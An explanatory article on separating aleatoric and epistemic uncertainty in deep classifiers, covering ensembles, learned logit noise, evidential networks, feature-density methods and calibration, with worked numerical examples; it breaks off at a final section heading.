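# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep classifiers, and prediction difficulty as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty

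## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a classifier?

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) comes from chance or noise in the data, so the input does not determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) comes from what the model has not learned. The distinction is much older than neural networks, but it became popular in deep learning only after work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that by 2024 a new preprint on the subject appeared nearly every day.

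The distinction appeals to practitioners because each kind of uncertainty has its own remedy. Measuring them is hard, and a common shortcut is to assume that the inputs a model predicts badly are the ones with noisy labels. Whether this shortcut works depends on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean, and researchers have defined them in several ways.

### Classifiers and their probabilities

A classifier assigns an input x, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers. It computes a score for each class and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's output, p(x),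 is the list of these probabilities.

A classifier's output probabilities are an estimate of the label distribution η(x), the true probability of each class given the input. For example, if 60% of all the images that match a smudged digit pixel for pixel were written as a 4 and 40% as a 9, then η(x) is 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9". Nobody observes η(x) directly. A training set usually has one label per image, which is a single draw from η(x).

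Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −q log q over the classes, where q is each class's probability, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. A 50/50 distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, a 60/40 distribution has 0.97 bits, a 99/1 distribution has 0.08 bits, and a distribution with all its probability on one class has zero.

The Bayes-optimal decision is the one with the lowest expected loss under η(x). If all mistakes have the same loss, it is the most likely class. For the smudge that is "4", which will be wrong 40% of the time. That 40% is the Bayes error, and no classifier given only the smudge can do better. Unequal losses can change the decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which calling a sick patient healthy has a loss of 10, calling a healthy patient sick has a loss of 1,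 and referring the case to a doctor has a loss of 0.5. The best policy is to refer every patient whose probability of disease is between 5% and 50%, even though each of them is more likely to be healthy than sick.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with probability 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated model may still fail to distinguish one image from another. If half of all images show a 4 and half show a 9, a model that outputs 50/50 for every image is perfectly calibrated. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if wrong predictions are the positive cases, suppose two of them have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and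 two right predictions have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random score would get 0.5 on average.

### Two images with the same output

A handwritten digit can be so blurred that it could be a 4 or a 9. If 60% of digits blurred this way are 4s, a model with unlimited training data would learn that percentage but still could not determine which digit this one is, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. A model can also be uncertain about a clear image. Suppose a model that classifies animals as birds or mammals is given a sharp photograph of a pangolin, and its training set had no pangolins. A pangolin is a mammal, so η(x) assigns probability 1 to that class, and any uncertainty in the model's output is epistemic.

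The softmax probabilities may be 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, the standard survey of the subject, make the same contrast without a model. A person may be equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary settles only the second question. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, where a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of an estimate of 20%. The forecaster who is sure of the 50% knows the distribution, which is spread out, while the one who is unsure of the 20% doubts the distribution itself.

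The blurred digit needs a new picture. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a product-search tool that asks the user to take another photo when its confidence is low. A human expert who saw only the same blurred image would be little help. For the pangolin, the model needs labelled pangolins in its training set or, until somebody collects them, help from a person who recognises the animal. A team that ignores this difference and buys labels wherever total uncertainty is high may spend its budget on blurred images, from which the model has nothing left to learn.

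### Where aleatoric uncertainty comes from

Some inputs are ambiguous even when nothing is missing from them. One photograph in ImageNet, a large image benchmark, shows a cluttered desk and is labeled "desk", but Mucsányi and colleagues point out that "screen", "monitor" and "coffee mug" would also fit. The annotators could give only one label. A sloppy digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is also ambiguous, and seeing the original sheet of paper would not settle which digit it is.

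Labelling errors can create uncertainty even when the input is clear. If annotators randomly record 5% of 4s as 9s, a clear 4 has a 95% chance of being labelled 4 and a 5% chance of being labelled 9, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would reproduce this split, but carefully checking the labels would remove it. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) counts wrong labels, disagreement among annotators, and sensor noise as data uncertainty.

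In other cases a definite answer exists, but the measurement has lost it. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a partly hidden two-digit number that could be 41 or 11, and they include out-of-focus pictures in the same group. The blurred 4 also belongs here, because its writer knew which digit it was. These sources can all produce the same 60/40 label distribution, but they need different remedies. An ambiguous input needs a different question, such as one that allows several labels, a labelling error needs rechecking the label, and missing information needs another measurement.

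### Irreducible relative to what?

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often define as irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements. In the smudged-digit example, suppose that 60 of 100 identical smudges are 4s and 40 are 9s. Suppose also that the digits were written on a tablet that recorded the number of pen strokes, and that every writer used two strokes for a 4 and one for a 9. Adding the stroke count as a second feature identifies every digit with certainty, so the entropy drops from 0.97 bits to zero and the Bayes error from 40% to zero.

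A less reliable measurement reduces the uncertainty only partly. If the stroke count indicates the right digit 90% of the time, 58 cases show two strokes, of which 54 are 4s, and 42 show one stroke, of which 36 are 9s. The Bayes error is then 10% and the average entropy about 0.46 bits. An extra feature can never raise the average entropy, although it may make individual cases less certain.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. They conclude that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the context, and cite the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who held that the same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist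 in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that even a coin toss is no longer a matter of pure chance once the physical state of the coin is fully known. The ICLR post observes that this dependence on context is hard to ignore with chatbots, because a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, and uncertainty that was irreducible given one message may disappear with the next.

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on which data are collected. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction. Inputs take the value 0 or 1, and all the training data lie at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At 1, every label equals a single hidden bit. A model trained on these data has one bit of uncertainty about the label at 1, all of it epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would be certain of the label. No number of additional labels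 at 0 would reduce that uncertainty, but one label at 1 would remove it. Similarly, if only one training example in 10,000 lies at 1, a sample much smaller than 10,000 would barely reduce the uncertainty there.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that come from the form of the model. For example, suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. The switch positions fully determine the label, but logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, cannot represent this rule. Even with unlimited balanced data, it predicts 50/50 for all four possible inputs. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model of the chosen type, which makes the remaining one bit of uncertainty aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a better type of model would remove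 it.

### The case against the two-way split

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should replace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because they have so many readings. Researchers want to discuss a model's predictive uncertainty, how far more data would reduce it, how well the model performs, and how dispersed the data are. Two terms cannot distinguish all four, so people treat distinct quantities as one.

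In a usage traced to Gal and Kendall, "aleatoric" can refer to the entropy that would remain in a model's prediction after infinite training data, the entropy of the process that generates the training or test data, or the average entropy of the predictions from all plausible parameter settings. "Epistemic" can refer to the reduction in predictive entropy from infinite data, the entropy of the parameters, or the information that the next label is expected to provide about the parameters. These quantities coincide in special cases but generally differ. For example, many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same predictions, so high uncertainty about the parameters need not mean any uncertainty about the label.

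The table illustrates their warning against confusing a model's uncertainty with its performance or with noise in the data. It uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred.

| Case | η(x) | p(x) | Entropy of the model's output | Entropy of η(x) | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident on a smudge | 60/40 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.97 bits | 2.67 bits |
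| Undecided on a clear 4 | 100/0 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Accurate on a smudge | 60/40 | 60/40 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |

The three quantities agree only in the last row, where the model predicts η(x) exactly. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that a model's entropy can estimate its expected loss, but the estimate is computed from the model's own probabilities and may be inaccurate when those are wrong. They therefore insist on checking models against outside data.

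They start from a decision and its loss function rather than from the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under the model's probabilities. This is the variance for predictions scored by squared error and the entropy for probabilities scored by log loss. Splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts then requires specifying how the model learns and how new data will be gathered, which fits well with Young's result.

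Sale and colleagues defend the dichotomy against this objection in a 2026 reply, quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026). They attribute its alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, keep the split but call it a modelling convention that the data alone do not fix. The objection seems decisive against loose usage, and it requires each word to have one meaning. It is much weaker against the underlying ideas, since Bickford Smith and colleagues keep the dispersion of the data as a quantity in their own scheme.

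### The definitions used from here on

Aleatoric uncertainty here means the uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew η(x) exactly. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, describes it in nearly the same way. We hold the features and the labelling procedure fixed, so η(x) includes any random errors that annotators make. Epistemic uncertainty means the uncertainty that comes from not knowing η(x), whether because of too little data, data from the wrong places or an unsuitable type of model. Total uncertainty includes both. The numbers that a method computes, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, are estimates of these quantities and may be bad ones. Losses and error rates measure performance, not uncertainty.

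The main reason for this choice is that η(x) does not depend on any model. Using prediction difficulty as a proxy means inferring label noise from a model's failures. If noise were defined by the model's outputs or errors, that inference would be partly true by definition. With noise defined by η(x), the inference can be wrong, and in principle labelling the same input repeatedly can reveal the error. The definitions also match the way expected loss on an input (the pointwise risk) separates into a part that depends only on η(x) and a part due to the model, as Alamri and colleagues set out for a broad family of losses.

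Inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes fit poorly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For example, a photograph of a shoe has no correct label in a digit classifier, so it has no meaningful η(x). Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Position* that such inputs call for a third category, domain uncertainty, and a separate model of which inputs are typical of the training data. The pangolin doesn't raise this problem because its correct label, "mammal", is one of the classes.

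## How do deep classifiers estimate the two kinds of uncertainty?

A blurred digit and a photograph of a pangolin can produce the same softmax output, so a method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty also needs to estimate how far p(x) may be from η(x). Statisticians express this with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of η(x). Someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times would have a distribution with a narrow peak near 50/50, while someone who has just picked the coin up would have a broad one that gives some weight to the coin nearly always landing tails.

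Ensembles approximate a distribution over class probabilities with a few models, and evidential networks output one directly. Other methods instead learn a noise level for each input or measure how close the input is to the training data.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

A deep ensemble is several networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the data largely determine the prediction, the networks usually agree. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that ensembles usually have five to ten networks, because each one takes a lot of computation to train.

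Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, approximate an ensemble with less computation by using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. If dropout stays on after training, running the same image through the network 50 times gives 50 slightly different predictions, which serve as the ensemble's predictions. In Bayesian terms, each run uses an approximate sample from the posterior, the distribution over plausible weights given the training data.

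The most common way to turn the members' predictions into two numbers uses entropy. Averaging the predictions and taking the entropy of the average gives the total uncertainty. Taking the entropy of each member's prediction and averaging those entropies gives the aleatoric estimate. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the epistemic estimate:

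entropy of the average prediction = average entropy + mutual information

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why we treat the average entropy as aleatoric. If we knew which ensemble member was right, we would have no epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of that member's prediction would be purely aleatoric. Since we don't know, we average the entropy over the members.

The table applies the formula to ensembles of two members that all have the same average prediction, 50/50.

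| Members' predictions | Total (bits) | Average entropy: aleatoric (bits) | Mutual information: epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*JUCAL* compares ensemble members to doctors. Members that all output 50/50 are like doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, while members that output 100/0 and 0/100 are like doctors who confidently contradict each other. A patient who heard only the average opinion could not tell these situations apart.

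Mutual information is also the average distance from each member's prediction to the group's average prediction, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a member at 90/10 and an average of 50/50, this distance is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. The other member is equally far away, so the average is 0.53 bits, as in the table.

Variance can replace entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, split the variance of a prediction into the average variance within the members (aleatoric) and the variance between their means (epistemic). If we code the two classes as 0 and 1, the members at 90/10 and 10/90 each have a variance of 0.09, and their means, 0.9 and 0.1, have a variance of 0.16. The sum is 0.25, the variance of a fair coin. The aleatoric share is 36%, compared with 47% in the table,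 so even the proportions depend on the choice of measure.

### Objections to the entropy split

With two classes, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates add up to at most 1 bit, so if the aleatoric estimate reaches 1 bit, the epistemic estimate must be zero. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a model that has seen no data is completely ignorant of η(x), so an ideal measure of its epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, and so should the total. If both maxima are 1 bit, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric estimate of zero, even if the image is ambiguous. They conclude that this difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

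Critics also object that mutual information is not an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to every label distribution from 0/100 to 100/0, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The formula then gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information reaches 1 bit only when half the probability is on 100/0 and half on 0/100. Someone with that belief is not completely ignorant, because they know that the label is fully determined and lack only its value. Mutual information therefore measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

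Mutual information also depends on where on the probability scale the members disagree. Members at 40/60 and 60/40 have 0.03 bits of mutual information, while members at 80/20 and 100/0 have 0.11 bits, even though both pairs differ by 20 percentage points. This dependence is easier to defend, because under log loss the difference between "unlikely" and "impossible" matters more than an equal difference near the middle.

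The 0.72 bits is also partly defensible, because it is the correct average of the label distributions' entropies if every distribution really is equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the aleatoric term is the model's current best guess. They object that the guess can't be separated from what the model has learned, and that nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. If all the members make the same overconfident prediction for a smudge, the aleatoric estimate is too low, and if they all make the same uncertain prediction for a clear 4, it is too high. The members agree in both cases, so the epistemic estimate is zero and doesn't reveal the error.

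Such agreement is common because an ensemble varies only some of the sources of error. Haußmann and colleagues list four sources of epistemic uncertainty: random variation in training, the particular sample of data, a model that cannot represent the true pattern, and inputs from outside the training domain. Networks that differ only in their starting weights directly vary only the first. If all the members share an unsuitable form, they can all be wrong together. For example, logistic regressions cannot represent the rule about the two switches, so an ensemble of them would output 50/50 throughout. Its aleatoric estimate would be 1 bit and its epistemic estimate would be zero, even though the label has no noise.

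Wimmer and colleagues also tested the estimates in practice with ten-member ensembles and a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network and samples from it. When they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the images, the noise in the data stayed the same, but the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases. When they shrank images to about 3 × 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose as it should, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even though accuracy had collapsed.

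In the most telling test, networks learned to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones. As the test rectangles approached squares, the uncertainty should have been mainly aleatoric. The deep ensemble's estimates roughly matched this, but the Laplace approximation counted most of the uncertainty as epistemic. For random polygons, which belong to neither class, almost only the epistemic estimate rose under the Laplace approximation, while both estimates rose under the ensemble. Because both methods used the same data, the differences in how they split the uncertainty came from the methods.

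### Gaussian noise on the logits

Kendall and Gal's method has the network predict its own noise level. It is easiest to follow in regression, where the network predicts a number. For each input, the network outputs a prediction and a variance, and its loss is

(error)² / (2 × variance) + ½ × log(variance)

A large variance reduces the penalty for the error, and the second term penalizes large variances so that the network does not predict them everywhere. Suppose the error is 2. With a variance of 1 the loss is 2, with a variance of 4 it falls to 1.19, and with a variance of 100 it rises to 2.32. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Kendall and Gal point out that this method needs no "uncertainty labels", since the network learns the variance from the ordinary training targets.

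In classification, the model adds the noise to the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each logit. The model then draws many noisy sets of logits, applies softmax to each, and averages the probabilities. The network trains on the log loss of these averaged probabilities.

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. Suppose the network separates birds from mammals, and for some group of photos the difference averages 4 in favour of "bird". Without noise, the probability of "bird" is 0.98, and the loss is 0.03 bits when the label is "bird" and 5.8 bits when it is "mammal". If noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 4, the average probability of "bird" drops to 0.82, and the losses become 0.29 and 2.5 bits. The noise increases the average loss if every photo in the group is labelled "bird", but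 if 20% are labelled "mammal", it reduces the average loss from 1.18 to 0.72 bits, so training increases the variance.

This loss function uses difficulty as a proxy for noise. The network raises the variance where its predictions keep failing, and the loss contains no information about why they fail. The 20% might be birds that annotators mislabelled as mammals, or they might be clear, correctly labelled photos of bats that the network has not learned to tell from birds. The bats have no aleatoric uncertainty, because η(x) puts all its probability on "mammal" for each of them. But as long as the network treats the photos alike, the loss and the variance that minimizes it are the same in both cases.

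The regression version shows how the two causes mix. If the true noise has a variance of 1 and the network's prediction is off by 2, the average squared error is 1 + 2² = 5, and the network learns a variance of 5. It learns the noise alone only when its predictions are right on average. The network can also underestimate the noise. If it is large enough to memorise a wrong label, it has no remaining error on that example, so training does not raise the variance there.

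Kendall and Gal call this effect learned loss attenuation and present it as a benefit, which it often is for accuracy. Examples with a high predicted variance have less influence on training, which limits the damage from wrong labels. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) introduces a classification loss designed to reproduce this effect, so that the network is freer to predict something other than a wrong label.

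*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) gives the noisy logits a clearer meaning. In its model, each class has a utility made up of a fixed part and a random part, and the label is the class with the highest utility. If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution with the same spread for every input, the model is exactly the ordinary softmax classifier. Letting the spread depend on the input gives a classifier with input-dependent noise. Softmax is then a smooth approximation to picking the highest utility, and dividing the logits by a temperature controls how close the approximation is. A low temperature makes the approximation closer but the training signal more erratic.

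To test this, they corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They left four classes alone and changed the labels in the other six at rates from 10% to 60%. With a tuned temperature of 3, the network reached 85.9% accuracy on clean test labels, against 85.3% for Kendall and Gal's version, which has a temperature of 1. The gain is small but was statistically significant over 25 runs, which is evidence that the noise term helps prediction. It is weaker evidence that the variance measures noise, because a network can become more accurate without its variance matching the corruption rates.

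Collier and colleagues also connect the method to other techniques for handling wrong labels. One is MentorNet, which uses a second network to decide how much weight each training example should have. Collier and colleagues show that in regression, its objective is equivalent to the variance loss above. Another is Co-teaching, which trains two networks that pass each other the examples with small losses. The assumption is that these examples are more likely to have clean labels. Like the variance loss, both techniques treat a high loss as a sign of a noisy label, although they were designed only to limit the damage from wrong labels.

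A predicted variance does not capture epistemic uncertainty, so Kendall and Gal combine it with dropout. Each dropout pass through the network gives a mean and a variance. In regression, the average of the variances is the aleatoric estimate and the spread of the means is the epistemic one. When the network labeled every pixel in street scenes, the aleatoric estimate was high along the edges of objects and for distant objects, where pixels are hard to assign even in principle. Where the network missed a footpath in one scene, the epistemic estimate rose but the aleatoric one did not. The predicted variance is learned from errors on the training data, so it need not rise when the network fails on a new image. Kendall and Gal also warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

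With two classes, the labels for a single input cannot determine the variance, because an ordinary softmax can produce any average probability that the noisy model can. In the bird example, a mean difference of 1.5 with no noise would also give a probability of 0.82. The variance the network learns therefore depends on how it shares information between inputs and on the details of training. It is better treated as one component of p(x) than as a measurement of noise. Later work has still kept the design, and *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023) builds on classifiers with this kind of Gaussian noise.

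### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

Evidential networks, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, need only one network and one pass, whereas ensembles need several networks or several passes. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard second-order distribution for classes, instead of a single list of probabilities. There is one parameter per class, and each is a positive number. Dividing each parameter by their sum gives the predicted probabilities, and the sum behaves like a count of imaginary observations.

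For example, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict 50/50. With (1, 1), every label distribution is equally plausible, and the entropy split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With (50, 50), most of the probability lies close to 50/50, and the split is 0.99 and 0.01. Many evidential methods skip the entropy split and treat a low sum of the parameters as high epistemic uncertainty.

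The network is hard to train because it has to learn how spread out its Dirichlet distribution should be, but each training image comes with only one label. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examined the losses that researchers had proposed for this. A common one scores a label distribution drawn from the Dirichlet against the image's label and averages that score over all possible draws.

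That loss is always lowest when the network expresses no uncertainty about the label distribution. Suppose the network predicts a probability of 0.6 for a class and we score it by squared error. If the label is that class, a prediction fixed at 0.6 has a loss of 0.16. A prediction spread equally over 0.4 and 0.8 has the same average but a loss of 0.20. If the label is the other class, the losses are 0.36 and 0.40. The spread adds 0.04 to the loss whatever the label is, so the network minimises its loss by predicting a single label distribution with no spread, even after very few examples. Spread also increases log loss, because log loss is convex too.

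Some evidential methods score only the mean of the Dirichlet. Parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) give the same mean, so their losses are identical for every label and the data can't distinguish between them. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, and the parameters varied widely from run to run.

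The usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises distributions for being narrow. This prevents the collapse to false certainty, but the weight of the term, which the engineer chooses, then determines how uncertain the network is. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and computed the loss-minimising distribution after 100 tosses, measuring its spread by an entropy that could range from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 bits (complete ignorance). The entropy was 0 bits with a weight of 0, 6.5 with 0.1, 8.2 with 1 and 9.7 with 10. The coin's bias also had little effect on the spread. After 100,000 tosses, a coin that lands heads 5% of the time got almost the same spread as a fair one, although its probability of heads is easier to estimate precisely.

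Jürgens and colleagues describe the regulariser as an uncertainty budget, because its weight in effect fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples. They proposed a reference for judging the estimates, which is to draw many training sets of the same size, train an ordinary network on each, and measure how much the predictions for a given input vary. They did this with 100 artificial training sets whose label distribution they knew, and compared the results with those of evidential networks. Without a regulariser, the networks trained on the averaged loss gave far too little uncertainty. Adding one widened the range of predictions, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data, and changing the regulariser's weight did not bring it much closer.

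Their reference captures only how predictions vary with the sample of data, so a model that makes the same mistake on every sample would look certain. It is still a fair test of evidential networks, which are supposed to express the uncertainty of an ordinary network of the same design.

### Why single labels cannot teach a second-order distribution

These failures might have come from the particular losses used. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether a better loss could exist. Ordinary probabilities have good losses, such as log loss and squared error. These are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, for example, must report 70%.

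A simple example shows why this fails for beliefs about probabilities. Alice is certain that a coin is fair. Bob is certain that it has either two heads or two tails, and considers these equally likely. Both expect the next toss to be heads with probability 0.5, so if a loss compares a report with the result of one toss, any report has the same expected loss for Alice as for Bob. No loss of this kind can be strictly proper, because if Alice's true belief were the uniquely best report for her, it would also be the uniquely best report for Bob, who would then have to misstate his own belief.

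Bengs and colleagues prove that two broad families of losses can't provide even the weaker guarantee, that honesty is never worse than the alternatives. One family tends to produce distributions that are too narrow, and the other distributions that are too flat. The two families don't cover every loss, so some unusual loss might provide the weaker guarantee, but the argument about Alice and Bob would still apply to it.

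Collecting more labels per image does not fix the method. A hundred labels for the same image would greatly improve the estimate of η(x), but they would not be draws from a second-order distribution, because η(x) is a fixed property of the image. Bengs and colleagues write that such a sample "cannot exist even in principle" and conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian. It must start from a prior, a statement of what is plausible before seeing the data, and the resulting uncertainty will depend partly on that prior. Ensembles and dropout avoid this objection because they do not train a network to output its own epistemic uncertainty. In practice, though, the spread in their predictions comes from the random starting weights, the dropout rate and similar choices.

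Jürgens and colleagues offer the best defence of evidential networks, which is that many applications only need scores that rank inputs correctly. To detect out-of-distribution inputs, for example, a score only has to be higher for a shoe than for a digit. They suggest that evidential scores may work by estimating how common an input's features were in the training data. However, the scores may also rank inputs poorly. In a recent ImageNet comparison by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, evidential networks were among the worst at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

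### Softmax entropy and feature density

If epistemic uncertainty depends on distance from the training data, a method can measure that distance directly. Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues did this in 2021 with Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which needs one ordinary network and one forward pass. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of the softmax output, and epistemic uncertainty from the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. After training, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and adds the Gaussians together, weighted by how common the classes are. The resulting density is high for inputs whose features resemble those of many training examples and low for unfamiliar inputs.

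Suppose two equally common classes form round clusters in a two-feature space, centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. A blurred digit has features (2, 0), halfway between the clusters, and a strange input has features (2, 6). Each input is equally far from the two centres, so a classifier based on these clusters outputs 50/50 for both. The density is about 0.02 at (2, 0) and about 66 million times lower at (2, 6). The softmax entropy is meaningful for the blurred digit because the training data contain similar cases, but the low density at the strange input is a reason to disregard the entropy there.

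The warning matters even more when the softmax is confident. At (10, 0) the same classifier gives the nearer class a probability of almost exactly 1, but the density is about 66 million times lower than at the centre of that class. One therefore has to check the density first and use the entropy only if the density is high enough.

This only works if unfamiliar inputs have features unlike those of the training data. An ordinary network may discard information that does not help it separate its training classes, so a pangolin could end up with the same features as a common mammal, a problem called feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues counter it with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify differences between inputs. Together, these encourage the network to keep the features of different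 inputs distinct.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty from feature density avoids the additivity problem, because a density is not in bits and doesn't have to be added to an entropy. However, density measures only whether the model has seen similar inputs, not whether it has learned their labels, so it captures only part of epistemic uncertainty. If the training set contains many bats and the network still confuses them with birds, their features lie in a dense region. The epistemic estimate will be low, and the softmax may settle at 80/20. The method then treats the network's failure as noise in the data, much as Gaussian logits do.

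### Calibrating the two parts separately

How much an ensemble's members disagree depends on choices that engineers usually make for other reasons. According to the JUCAL paper, training each member on a different random resample of the data produces more disagreement than training every member on the full set. Learning rate, batch size and dropout rate also affect disagreement. There is no reason to expect these choices to produce the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, or to expect the aleatoric and epistemic estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

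The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. When applied to an ensemble's average prediction, it shifts uncertainty on every input in the same direction, so no single temperature can correct an ensemble that is underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

*JUCAL* uses two constants. One is a temperature that applies to each ensemble member separately and mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The other scales the distance between each member's logits and the ensemble's mean logits, which mainly adjusts the epistemic part. *JUCAL* tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out labelled examples.

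For example, take two classes and an ensemble of two members, and consider the difference between each member's two logits. On a familiar input, both members have a difference of 2, so the ensemble's probability for the favoured class is 0.88. On an unfamiliar input, the differences are 3 and 1, and the average probability is 0.84. Tripling each member's distance from the mean difference leaves the probability for the familiar input at 0.88, because the members agree. On the unfamiliar input, the differences become 5 and −1, and the average probability falls to 0.63.

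JUCAL was tested on ensembles of fine-tuned language models, with 17 million to 770 million parameters, for six text-classification tasks. Each task had a full training set and a version with 10% of the data. Compared with existing calibration methods, JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20%. A prediction set lists enough classes to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, here usually 99%. In some cases a five-member ensemble with JUCAL did better than a 50-member ensemble with temperature scaling, while needing about a tenth of the computation to run.

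The developers also compared the two estimates between the small and full training sets. As the data increased, the epistemic estimate fell on all six tasks with 50 members and on five of the six with five members. The aleatoric estimate usually did not fall systematically. Theory predicts this pattern, whereas Wimmer and colleagues found falling aleatoric estimates in uncalibrated models.

The result suggests that part of the problem with ensembles is scale, which two constants can correct, but it does not establish that either estimate is accurate. Log loss scores only the average prediction, so for any one input it cannot distinguish members that all predict 50/50 from members split evenly between 100/0 and 0/100. JUCAL instead uses many inputs to estimate how much less reliable predictions tend to be where members disagree. Where the members agree on a wrong answer, as they may about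 the bats, scaling up their disagreement has no effect. An aleatoric estimate can also stay constant as the data grow and still be too high or too low, and checking that requires independent knowledge of η(x).

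## Do the two estimates measure different things?

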